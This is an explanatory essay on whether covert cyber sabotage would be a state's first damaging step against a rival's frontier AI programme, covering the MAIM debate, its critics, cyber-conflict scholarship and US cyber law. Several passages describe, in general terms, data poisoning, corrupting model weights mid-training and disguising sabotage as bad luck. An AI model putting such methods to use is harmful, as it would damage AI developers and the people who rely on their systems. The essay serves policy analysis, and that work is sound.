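# Covert cyber sabotage as a first preventive step against a rival's AI programme

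## What a preventive cyber attack on an AI programme would be

A state that believes a rival is close to a decisive lead in artificial intelligence may try to damage the rival's AI programme before it gains that lead. One way to do this is covert cyber sabotage, which means secretly interfering with the computers and equipment the programme runs on. The question is whether sabotage is the most likely first step, and whether military cyber commands, which would probably carry it out, are inclined to do so.

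The two states are nearly always the United States and China. Writers usually describe the feared lead as one in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, or in superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost all of them. Nobody knows whether or when either will arrive, but people in Washington have begun to plan for the possibility. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that US policymakers run an exercise to test when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

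### The vocabulary

Preventive action aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, when no attack by the rival is imminent. The usual example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapon. Preemptive action aims to stop an attack that the state believes is imminent. Israel justified its strikes on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 as preemptive.

Sabotage is preemptive only if it is meant to stop an imminent attack. Sabotaging a rival three weeks away from finishing an AGI would still be prevention, because finishing an AGI does not mean the rival is about to attack anyone. Writers on AI often blur this distinction. In a December commentary, CNAS (2025) described one pole of the AGI debate as "military preemption to ensure no one can build such a capability", which is prevention. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, the Chinese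 state newspaper's reply to the 2026 report, likewise uses "preemptive strike" for an attack meant to keep China from reaching AGI first. The word matters because governments find it much easier to defend a strike that stops an imminent attack than one that stops a rival from gaining a capability.

Three more terms describe what intruders do inside a computer system. Cyber espionage is entering a system to copy information, such as the code a laboratory uses to train its models, without altering how the system works. Cyber sabotage is entering a system to disrupt, degrade or destroy it, its data or the equipment it controls. Changing the laboratory's code so that training goes wrong without the laboratory noticing would be sabotage, as was the use of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Pre-positioning is gaining and keeping access to a system in order to disrupt it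 later. For example, intruders might obtain working passwords for a data centre's cooling controls and keep them without interfering with the cooling.

A covert operation hides its sponsor's role, or at least keeps it deniable, even if everyone notices the effect. For example, a data centre might lose power without anyone being able to prove who cut it. A clandestine operation goes unnoticed altogether, as when a sabotaged training run gives disappointing results and the engineers blame their own settings. Sabotage can be both covert and clandestine, at least for a while. A state that wants to slow a programme for months would prefer this, because the engineers would have no reason to look for an intruder.

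Espionage and sabotage begin with the same access. Intruders find a way in (a stolen password, an unpatched device, a supplier's software update, a bribed employee), gain wider permissions, move from machine to machine until they reach the one they want, and leave themselves a way back. Up to that point, their work may look identical whether they intend to spy by copying files out or to commit sabotage by changing something.

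A defender who finds intruders at an early stage may be unable to tell whether they intend to spy or to sabotage. A state already spying on an AI laboratory has part of what it would need to sabotage the laboratory. But sabotage tends to reveal or destroy the state's access, and the state then loses whatever information it was getting, which is known as intelligence loss.

Spying and sabotage overlap only in part, and spies who can read a laboratory's email could still be a long way from being able to stop its chips. Damaging machinery takes detailed knowledge of the equipment, and often a program written specifically for it. The network that runs a site's pumps and switchgear may also be separate from the one that holds the model.

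### What a frontier AI project consists of

A frontier project is one that builds the most capable models of its day. The expensive part is "compute", which CNAS (2025) describes as specialised chips, housed in massive data centres, that train, enhance and run the models. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Project Rainier, the Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, roughly three quarters of the output of a large nuclear reactor. The OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. Racks of AI chips consume between 30 and 250 kilowatts each and need liquid cooling above 100 kilowatts, so operators who lose a new building can't simply move the equipment into an older one.

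Those figures come from estimates for eleven American and Chinese data centres in *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper by researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. *AI Sovereignty* compares AI capacity to combat air power. Aircraft have to return to an airfield or a carrier, which an enemy can find. Data centres likewise sit at fixed, known addresses, with power lines and water pipes running to them.

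The rest of a project is harder to locate. A training run produces a model. Thousands of chips work in step for weeks or months, processing enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Chips fail often at that scale, so engineers save a copy of the unfinished model at regular intervals, called a checkpoint, and restart from the last good one after a breakdown. The finished model is also a set of files. A thief could carry it away on a few disks, and its owner can keep copies in several places, so destroying a building destroys the model only if every copy was inside.

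The programme also includes the researchers and engineers who design the training runs, and the electricians and technicians who keep the sites operating. Much of what a laboratory knows about which training methods work, and which looked promising but failed, is in the researchers' heads.

### The steps open to a worried state

Diplomacy is the mildest option. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI-related risks among the results of the first two meetings, though such communication does not limit what either side may build.

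Export controls withhold something the rival needs, above all chips, and the United States has used them against China for four years.

Spying and theft can help a state catch up with a rival. The 2026 CNAS report recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. But theft does not slow the rival's programme, so it is a poor tool for a state that fears what the rival will do with the technology, rather than one that fears being without it.

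Covert cyber sabotage is the first item on the list that does damage. Help Net Security describes intrusions into a data centre's power and cooling controls, tampering with the chip supply chain, and data poisoning, which means planting corrupt examples in a model's training data. According to research cited there, poisoning needs a near-constant number of bad samples however large the training set is, so it would require few resources. But corrupting some of a model's behaviour is much easier than setting back a national programme. The article also says the methods an adversary would reach for first "sit largely in the cyber domain", which is a judgement rather than a result. The Maryland and Sandia model is qualitative, with no numerical simulation, and the researchers left both data poisoning and the chip supply chain for later work.

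Covert physical sabotage includes setting fire to a transformer, tampering with a cooling pump, or attacking a key engineer and making it look like an accident. In practice it is hard to separate from cyber sabotage, since an agent inside the building may plug in the infected drive.

In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Jacob Stokes, lead author of the 2026 CNAS report, places sabotage before open strikes. A trailing state could try to sabotage the leader's systems, "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations", and he thinks that cyber attacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Missiles and bombs are his "final option", with the most risk of escalation. The headline overstates the report, whose executive summary recommends an exercise and no attack. Stokes treats physical infiltration and cyber attack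 as the same step, so he does not specify which a state would try first.

States have already attacked data centres openly. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain; Help Net Security reports regional outages. About a month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other technology firms as possible military targets. *AI Sovereignty* argues that data centres have already become strategic targets. But Iran's list also included the aircraft maker Boeing, which suggests that Iran was aiming at what supports its enemy now. This is weak evidence that any state would bomb a data centre to prevent a future lead in AI.

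### What "first" means

On a wide reading of "first", the United States took the first preventive step several years ago. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, released controls on advanced computing chips, items for making semiconductors, and supercomputer uses, as recorded in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The official grounds were national security and military use, but three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. The controls fit the definition of preventive action because they aimed to hold back a future capability when no Chinese attack was imminent.

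The controls have both tightened and loosened since. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes an October 2023 rule that barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy the best chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register text is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.

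In November 2026 the Bureau tightened its rules again, this time to restrict the renting of chips. The interim rule has been in force since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, rates a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, a tiny fraction of the computing power at a site like Project Rainier. Exports to five countries where the Bureau sees a risk of diversion (Thailand, its three Southeast Asian neighbours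 named above, and Brazil) also need licences, with some exceptions for American-owned users. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027 and may change again.

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Taken at face value, that is a policy of keeping China a fixed distance behind.

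From here on, the "first" preventive step means the first one that damages the rival's programme, by leaving its computers, data, equipment, buildings or people in a worse state than before. If it meant the first preventive step of any kind, sabotage would not qualify, because export controls came earlier. If it meant the first secret entry into the rival's systems, the answer would almost certainly be espionage, which both countries routinely practise against each other.

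This definition sorts acts by kind rather than by how much harm they do, because damage inside another country raises questions that a licensing rule does not: whether the act is lawful, who has the authority to order it, whether the victim will hit back, and whether soldiers or spies should do it. A chip embargo may well deprive China of more computing power than any hack could, so someone who cares only about the size of the delay could object that the definition leaves out the most effective measure on the list.

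Pre-positioning doesn't count as sabotage until somebody uses the access. Shipping a rival deliberately flawed chips does count, unlike hiring away its best engineers. Poisoned text left on the open web for a rival to collect is the oddest case, because it can damage a model without anyone entering the developer's systems, but it fits cyber sabotage better than anything else on the list. Clandestine sabotage that works leaves no public trace, so the first damaging step the public hears about may not be the first one a state took.

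## Three views of what a state would do first

Writers give three accounts of what a state would do if it feared that a rival was about to win the race to superintelligence. One is that it would covertly sabotage the rival's programme and attack openly only if sabotage failed. Another is that it would keep spying, steal what it could, withhold chips and harden its own laboratories, because sabotage would delay the rival only briefly and lose the state its access to the rival's systems. Some scholars of cyber conflict regard cyber attack mainly as an aid to armed force, which suggests a third account, that the state would hold back serious sabotage until it was also launching military strikes.

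Hardly anyone has treated the order of these steps as a question in its own right. Most of the published debate is about whether the threat of sabotage could keep the peace between AI powers. Some writers doubt that it could but still expect sabotage to happen.

### Covert sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the fullest case. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They argue that great powers can and will disable any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and that knowing this will deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy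 it in reply.

The argument starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether or not the rival could control it. A rival in control could speed up all its military research at once, and might find a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons, for example by locating every submarine and mobile launcher. Everyone would be in danger if the rival lost control. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI. They point out that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these precedents are equally good evidence that states consider prevention and decide against it.

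Hendrycks and colleagues set out an explicit order of steps. A state begins with espionage, so that it knows what to hit. It then moves to covert sabotage, in which planted or blackmailed insiders tamper with model weights, training data or chip factories, and hackers quietly degrade training so that the finished model is mediocre. If covert sabotage is too limiting, the state openly attacks cooling systems or nearby power plants. Its leaders might consider bombing data centres only if that fails, and Hendrycks and colleagues think such bombing is "likely unnecessary". A further step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

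They also explain why training runs are good targets for sabotage. The results of a run are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so sabotage may be mistaken for bad luck. An intruder could corrupt the model's weights during training, or interfere with the software that handles faulty chips. They think a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get into most companies. The attacks are plausible, but the three do not estimate how long any of them would delay a project.

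In their account, the victim can do little about the sabotage. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. A state that understands this has to assume that its rivals will wreck its bid before it is finished, so it may not make one.

Versions of the paper differ on whether states would carry out sabotage or only threaten it. According to the executive summary first released in March 2025, states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the expert version of April, the same sentence says they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". But the main text of the expert version still says that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* covers both possibilities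 with the phrase "threaten or employ preventive sabotage".

If the threat of sabotage works, the first step is a warning and no sabotage takes place, so any actual sabotage means that deterrence has already failed at least once. Covert sabotage is also a poor way to warn a rival. An attack that goes unnoticed slows the project without frightening its owners, and once they realise what happened, the attacker has lost much of the cover that made the method attractive.

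Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state whether or not it could identify the culprit. That seems right for a general fear of sabotage. But they also write that early sabotage can serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line, which requires the rival to notice the sabotage and have a fair idea of who did it and why.

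In the same essay, Hendrycks and Khoja respond to critics who had suggested that states might lack the foresight to act in time. They argue that "cyber command does not need much excuse to develop attacks against AI data centers", since spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it are part of its job even when little is at stake. Their claim covers only developing an attack, and launching one is a separate decision. Organisation theory gives some reason to think that a command will press to use what it has built, but they don't make that argument.

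CNAS also supports the view that a frightened state would try sabotage first, but it gives reasons to doubt that states will be so frightened. Its 2026 report, whose lead author Jacob Stokes puts sabotage before missiles, divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and both have it. The case for preventive sabotage is strongest at the cusp. But the report warns that if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, the phases may blur together and a government might not know that it had reached the moment to act. The report adds that AGI would not bring dominance automatically, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a bearable cost.

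Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined the sequence in detail in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's model in early 2027. The US president responds by authorising cyber attacks to sabotage China's leading AI company. The attacks do little immediate damage, because China has by then moved much of its computing power to one heavily guarded zone and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan, and later in the year American officials draw up plans for bombing Chinese data centres.

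A scenario is evidence only of what well-informed forecasters found believable, and this one gives weaker support to sabotage as a first step than it first appears to. Sabotage comes before any bombing but after theft, which achieves a good deal more. The saboteur is also the leading country, acting partly in revenge for a theft, rather than a trailing state trying to stop a rival from pulling away.

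### Spying, theft and denial

No one has made the full case for this view. The arguments for it come mainly from MAIM's critics, especially Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Both have worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

They doubt that any country will get far enough ahead to justify the risk. When they wrote, China was about six months behind the United States, and capabilities were advancing at what they call a digestible pace. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this could change with an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI systems doing AI research without people. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on doing a decade of research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate. A government would therefore have to judge how fast the gap could grow as well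 as how large it is today.

Nuclear weapons complicate the motive further. James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender can use decoys, randomise its movements and keep its systems off the network, and the attacker can never rehearse the actual strike. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND, an American policy research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Karl Mueller explains in the same volume why this argument may not reassure leaders. They act on what they believe a technology can do, so fear of a disarming strike could prompt preventive action even if the strike were impossible.

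A state that is still afraid might do better to steal the rival's model than to sabotage it. Wildeford and Delaney think that China very likely could steal any current model it wanted, and that theft could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. MAIM partly supports this view. Its escalation ladder puts stealing weights on the same rung as covert attacks on training runs, and both above ordinary espionage. But theft is a form of espionage, since the owner's copy still works, so some of what MAIM forecasts as sabotage supports the view that a state would steal instead.

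Theft serves some countries better than others. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China has less computing power than the United States, so it might fall behind even with the same models. The United States can also withhold chips from China much more easily than China can withhold them from the United States. He suggests that Russia, which can't otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason than China to attack. If he is right, the case for patience is strongest for the United States and weaker for countries with fewer chips.

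A state that preferred sabotage would still have to decide when to start. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem" in which a rival moves towards superintelligence in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that recursion would be a clear enough line, and that threats can work without precise lines anyway. Recursion may be a clear line as they define it, with a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation on their own. But a laboratory is more likely to hand over its research bit by bit, and there may be no particular day on which human researchers stop being needed.

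David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months to years, and that states could agree on earlier lines with wider margins.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Perry World House volume, add that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so even a good spy might not know which project to worry about. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, lists seven conditions for deterrence. The first two are that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red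 line, and that the other side can monitor the line. Recursion meets the first condition almost by definition, but it would happen on a company's own computers, where outsiders would struggle to monitor it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state with poor intelligence about its rival might attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but attribute it to the AI race itself, since states would know just as little if nobody had ever proposed MAIM. That is a fair defence of the policy, but poor intelligence also suggests that a state would first spy more. A government frightened because it can't tell how close its rival is has the greatest need for its sources inside the laboratory, and sabotage is one of the quickest ways to lose them. The exception is a state that believes it already knows enough and is running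 out of time.

What sabotage would achieve depends largely on how fast a training run recovers. Wildeford and Delaney note that owners can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere, and that cyber attacks alone may not stop a programme. Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are exposed because the hardware sits in enormous buildings, most laboratories have "remarkably lax" security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The last point does little to support their case for hacking, since blocking a supply chain is closer to an embargo.

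Rehman and his RAND colleagues also argue that even a believable threat of sabotage might fail to deter a state, because it would lose about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival destroy it. Let V be what the programme is worth to its owner and p the chance that sabotage destroys it. Stopping yields nothing, while carrying on yields (1 − p)V on average, which is more than nothing unless sabotage is certain to succeed. So the threat deters only if carrying on also brings some further loss, C, that is larger than (1 − p)V.

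The reply from Hendrycks and Khoja in effect lists things that raise C. The owner would have to spend heavily on hardening its sites, would reveal its intentions by doing so, and would face harsher attacks later. They may be right, but V is enormous if superintelligence is what they think it is, so C would have to be enormous too. If the RAND objection is right and threats don't stop the rival, a state that means to stop it has to do more than threaten. That makes MAIM less attractive as a policy and actual sabotage rather more likely.

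Fear of retaliation is a more direct reason not to act. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US nuclear posture review as saying that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with a nuclear strike. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja don't really answer this point, and one of their examples strengthens it. To show that vague threats can deter, they say that American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and that no rival seems interested in finding out which attacks would provoke it. If a vague threat protects the power grid, it might also protect data centres, and so deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

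The protection is probably weaker for small acts. Slowing a training run is clearly less serious than causing a national blackout, and Delaney regards cyber attacks, unlike missile strikes, as already normal between rivals. Mueller adds that covert attacks undermine threats of punishment, because the victim has to know whom to punish. Wildeford and Delaney count uncertain attribution among MAIM's weaknesses, but a saboteur would see it as an advantage. However, the acts a state could get away with may be too mild to be worth losing its access for.

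Several writers discuss alternatives to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney outline one for the United States, which they admit is risky. It would promise massive retaliation, harden AI projects against attack, and make it hard for others to gauge the projects' progress. Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into making it unlikely to succeed, threatening to punish it, and giving the other side reasons not to want it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour making the American AI industry resilient enough to keep working after an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war.

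All of this is advice, mostly to the country that is ahead, on how to avoid being sabotaged, and it gives little indication of what a country that has fallen behind would choose. The MAIM paper also argues against hardening in itself, because a rival might take a fortified data centre as a sign that its owner plans to rush to superintelligence, and it proposes that states agree not to build them. Delaney makes the related argument that anyone who wants saboteurs to stick to hacking should avoid giving laboratories the highest grade of computer security, because a rival who can't get in through the network is more likely to use explosives.

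Delaney's essay quantifies the dispute more than any of the others do. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the possible attacker, and he breaks MAIM into three premises.

| Premise | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
| Given that, China attacks and delays American AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
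| Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent for MAIM as a description of what will happen. (He says he treats the premises as largely independent. He doesn't have to, because each credence is already conditional on the ones before it.)

The first two premises matter more for the question of the first step, and together they come to 42 per cent. That figure is too low for the chance of sabotage in general. A damaging attack that delayed American laboratories by two months would fail Delaney's test, and China might sabotage a project without fearing anything as drastic as disempowerment. But the figure also covers every kind of attack, from hacking to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, so it can't be used as an estimate for cyber sabotage alone. It is also one person's judgement. Delaney finds the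 logic of attacking strong, but he isn't more confident because a government may find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin.

He is much less hesitant about the order. His list runs from cyber attacks through unattributed physical sabotage, assassinations and conventional missiles to nuclear weapons, and he thinks the likelihood falls greatly from first to last. China, he writes, "would likely begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage". So one of MAIM's main critics agrees with its authors about which damaging step would come first. The critics mainly dispute whether a state would take any such step, and whether it would gain much by doing so.

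### Sabotage alongside armed force

Scholars of cyber conflict raise a more basic doubt about whether computer attacks achieve much on their own. Erik Gartzke, an American political scientist, argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that such attacks work better as an addition to ordinary military force than as a replacement for it. The damage tends to be temporary because the victim finds and repairs the fault, so an attacker gains something lasting only by exploiting the interruption before it ends. Shutting down an air-defence radar for two hours, for example, is of little use to a state unless its bombers are on the way.

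Erica Borghard (now Lonergan) and Shawn Lonergan add some practical reasons in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). A state may not have a suitable attack ready when it wants one, because access takes a long time to gain and can be lost when the victim updates its software. The effects are uncertain and often limited. Using a capability may also reveal it, so leaders have to weigh the benefit of using it now against a greater need later. Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that such operations can be fast, intense or well controlled, but that improving one of these usually weakens the others.

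The same reasoning changes the order of steps against an AI programme. A state with good access to a rival's data centres would save that access for a war, or for the opening hours of a bombing campaign, when it would be most useful to confuse the defender and limit what it can see. Russia did something similar when its hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems on 24 February 2022, about an hour before it invaded Ukraine. Delaney gives another reason serious sabotage might wait. He writes that if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, further attacks on AI infrastructure on American soil would seem less outlandish.

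None of these scholars was writing about AI laboratories, so applying their arguments to them is an inference, and it has some weak points. Gartzke asks whether cyber attack can do what wars do, such as taking territory or forcing a government to give in, but a preventive saboteur wants only delay. Temporary damage may be enough if the race is close, and a few lost months could decide it if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion. Stuxnet is also a difficulty, since it broke machinery in peacetime and no air strike followed.

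There is little evidence that cyber attacks help military force. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, in *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), compared the timing of cyber attacks and fighting in Ukraine's war after 2014, with additional data from Syria, and found that the attacks had little or no effect on the fighting. Hackers had trouble keeping up with events on the battlefield, let alone shaping them. If that holds more widely, a state that saves good access to a rival's systems for a war may waste it.

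The Lonergans' work also gives the other side some support. They think states rarely answer a cyber attack with military force because such attacks seldom do enough harm to warrant it. A leader who believes this has less reason to hold back in peacetime. But this offers less reassurance to a saboteur who wants to do serious damage, since the attacks that go unanswered are largely those that did little harm.

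### Where the views part

Holders of the three views agree on more than their arguments suggest. They all expect espionage and don't expect a worried state to begin by bombing. They disagree on six questions, and there is at least some evidence on most of them.

1. **What do doctrine and law allow?** The sabotage-first view needs a government that can lawfully order damage inside another country in peacetime, or is willing to do so without a clear legal basis. If the rules reserve serious cyber attacks for armed conflict, sabotage is more likely to come with open force.

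2. **Do cyber commands lean towards action?** Hendrycks and Khoja assume that they are at least eager to prepare. If commanders also press to use what they have prepared, sabotage becomes likelier than its benefits alone would justify. If they value their sources more than disruption, the spies will usually win the argument.

3. **What would China do?** Nearly all of this literature is American, and much of it gives China the part of the saboteur. How China organises its cyber forces, and what it wants from its access to American networks, may not fit the part.

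4. **Does sabotage delay a weapons programme?** Stuxnet and the other attacks on weapons programmes are the nearest thing to a test. Long delays would favour the saboteurs, and short ones would support both the critics who think sabotage buys little and the scholars who think it needs armed force to follow it.

5. **Are AI projects similar targets?** A programme that can restore its model from a copy and resume within days is a poor target even if centrifuges were a good one. One whose engineers can no longer trust any of their copies might be a much better one.

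6. **Does the act stay secret and short of war?** The main attraction of covert sabotage over missiles is that the victim may not notice it, may not be able to prove who did it, or may choose not to hit back. If sabotage serious enough to matter would probably come to light and bring retaliation, that advantage shrinks, and a state may decide to keep spying or to wait until it is ready to fight.

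## What American cyber doctrine and law allow

An American president could probably find a lawful way to order the sabotage of a Chinese AI laboratory. But because American cyber doctrine is mostly about stopping hostile hackers, sabotaging a laboratory that only trains models would require a decision specifically authorising it.

### Persistent engagement

Covert cyber sabotage would probably involve Cyber Command, which runs the US military's cyber operations. Its commander also directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main electronic spying agency. Since 2018 Cyber Command has followed an approach called persistent engagement, which holds that cyber forces should be in continuous contact with adversaries rather than wait for crises.

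Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett set out the theory most fully in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). They have close ties to Cyber Command, which they advise. Goldman worked there as a strategist, and Harknett spent a year as its scholar in residence.

Their argument starts from the connections between networks, which let any state reach almost any other state's computers at any moment. Each new device or software update closes some ways in and opens others, so hackers can keep trying with little effort, and some will always get through. Few single intrusions are serious enough to start a war over, which makes threats of retaliation hard to believe. But small gains add up. Ten years of stolen designs can save a country's industry a great deal of research, even if the victim never has a reason to fight on any particular day. A state that waits for a serious attack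 before acting has therefore already lost ground. Its rivals choose the time and place, and it ends up fighting them inside its own networks.

Fischerkeller and his co-authors conclude that security in cyberspace comes from holding the initiative, which means finding weaknesses before the other side does and then closing or exploiting them. They present this as an alternative to war. A state that wanted to change the balance of power used to need an army, whereas North Korea's hackers have stolen large sums for a heavily sanctioned government without provoking an invasion. They expect most operations to stay below the level of an armed attack, because a state that provokes a war loses the advantage of making gains without fighting. Fischerkeller and Harknett had earlier called the tacit understanding to stay below that level "agreed competition".

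Someone who wanted to sabotage a rival's AI programme could find support in this theory. A decisive lead in AI would shift the balance of power more than any number of stolen designs, and the access an operation needs may be lost before a crisis. The theory also fits actual sabotage better than it fits MAIM as a policy of deterrence, because Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett think threats do little in cyberspace. A follower of theirs would ruin the training run and say nothing. But agreed competition depends on each side finding the other's gains tolerable. If two governments both believe that superintelligence will settle who dominates the century, neither is likely to treat the loss of its best model as a normal part of competition.

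### Defend forward

The official policy that developed alongside the theory is called defend forward. In its 2018 cyber strategy, the Defense Department said it would "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", even where the activity falls short of armed conflict. The source is usually a server or office in another country that the hackers work from. General Paul Nakasone, who ran Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024, explained the policy in *A Cyber Force for Persistent Operations* (2019) by comparing it to the navy, which doesn't defend the country by staying in port.

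Around the American elections of November 2018, according to the Washington Post, Cyber Command cut the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts on social media. The company was private, at least on paper, and posting under false names isn't strictly hacking. So civilian status doesn't protect a company from defend forward. But the Internet Research Agency was interfering in American politics at the time, which a laboratory doesn't do by training a model.

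In broader parts of the 2018 strategy, the department planned to act in day-to-day competition to preserve American military advantages, which a rival's AI could threaten. It also planned to collect intelligence and prepare cyber capabilities for use in a crisis, which would cover spying on a laboratory and establishing access to its systems in advance. But the department also endorsed a principle from a United Nations group of experts that states should not damage civilian critical infrastructure in peacetime. A laboratory's files are probably not critical infrastructure, but the substation that powers its data centre might be, because it may also serve a city.

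### Who has to approve an operation

Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012, and Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it the following year. The directive described offensive cyber operations as a way to advance national objectives around the world with little or no warning to the target, and told agencies to identify targets worth preparing operations against. So since at least 2012, American policy has allowed for cyber sabotage for purposes unrelated to fighting hackers.

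PPD-20 also made such operations slow to approve. Plans first went through committees, where the State Department could object that other governments would be angry and the spy agencies could object that they would lose their sources. The president then had to personally approve any operation likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious property damage, retaliation against the United States, or serious harm to its foreign policy or economy.

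Donald Trump replaced the directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in a March 2020 speech that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military cyber operations. Under such a delegation, Cyber Command can act within set limits without taking each operation to the White House. Joe Biden's officials reviewed the memorandum in 2022 and reportedly left most of it in place. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported that the second Trump administration planned to re-examine it too. Outsiders can't tell whether any current delegation covers a foreign technology programme.

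Operations by spies come under a different law, a 1991 statute that defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. Before a covert action begins, the president must sign a "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, though in an emergency the paperwork can follow within 48 hours. He must also tell the intelligence committees of Congress, normally in advance, but in extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight senior members. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) usually carries out covert action.

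The statute exempts "traditional" military activities. Lawyers argued for years over whether secret hacking far from any battlefield counted as traditional. Congress settled the matter in the defence authorisation act for 2019, which Trump signed in the same month as NSPM-13. Under Section 1632, clandestine military cyber operations are traditional military activities, so they need no finding. The Act treats an operation as clandestine if its planners intend it to be either hidden or unacknowledged, so the term also includes covert operations.

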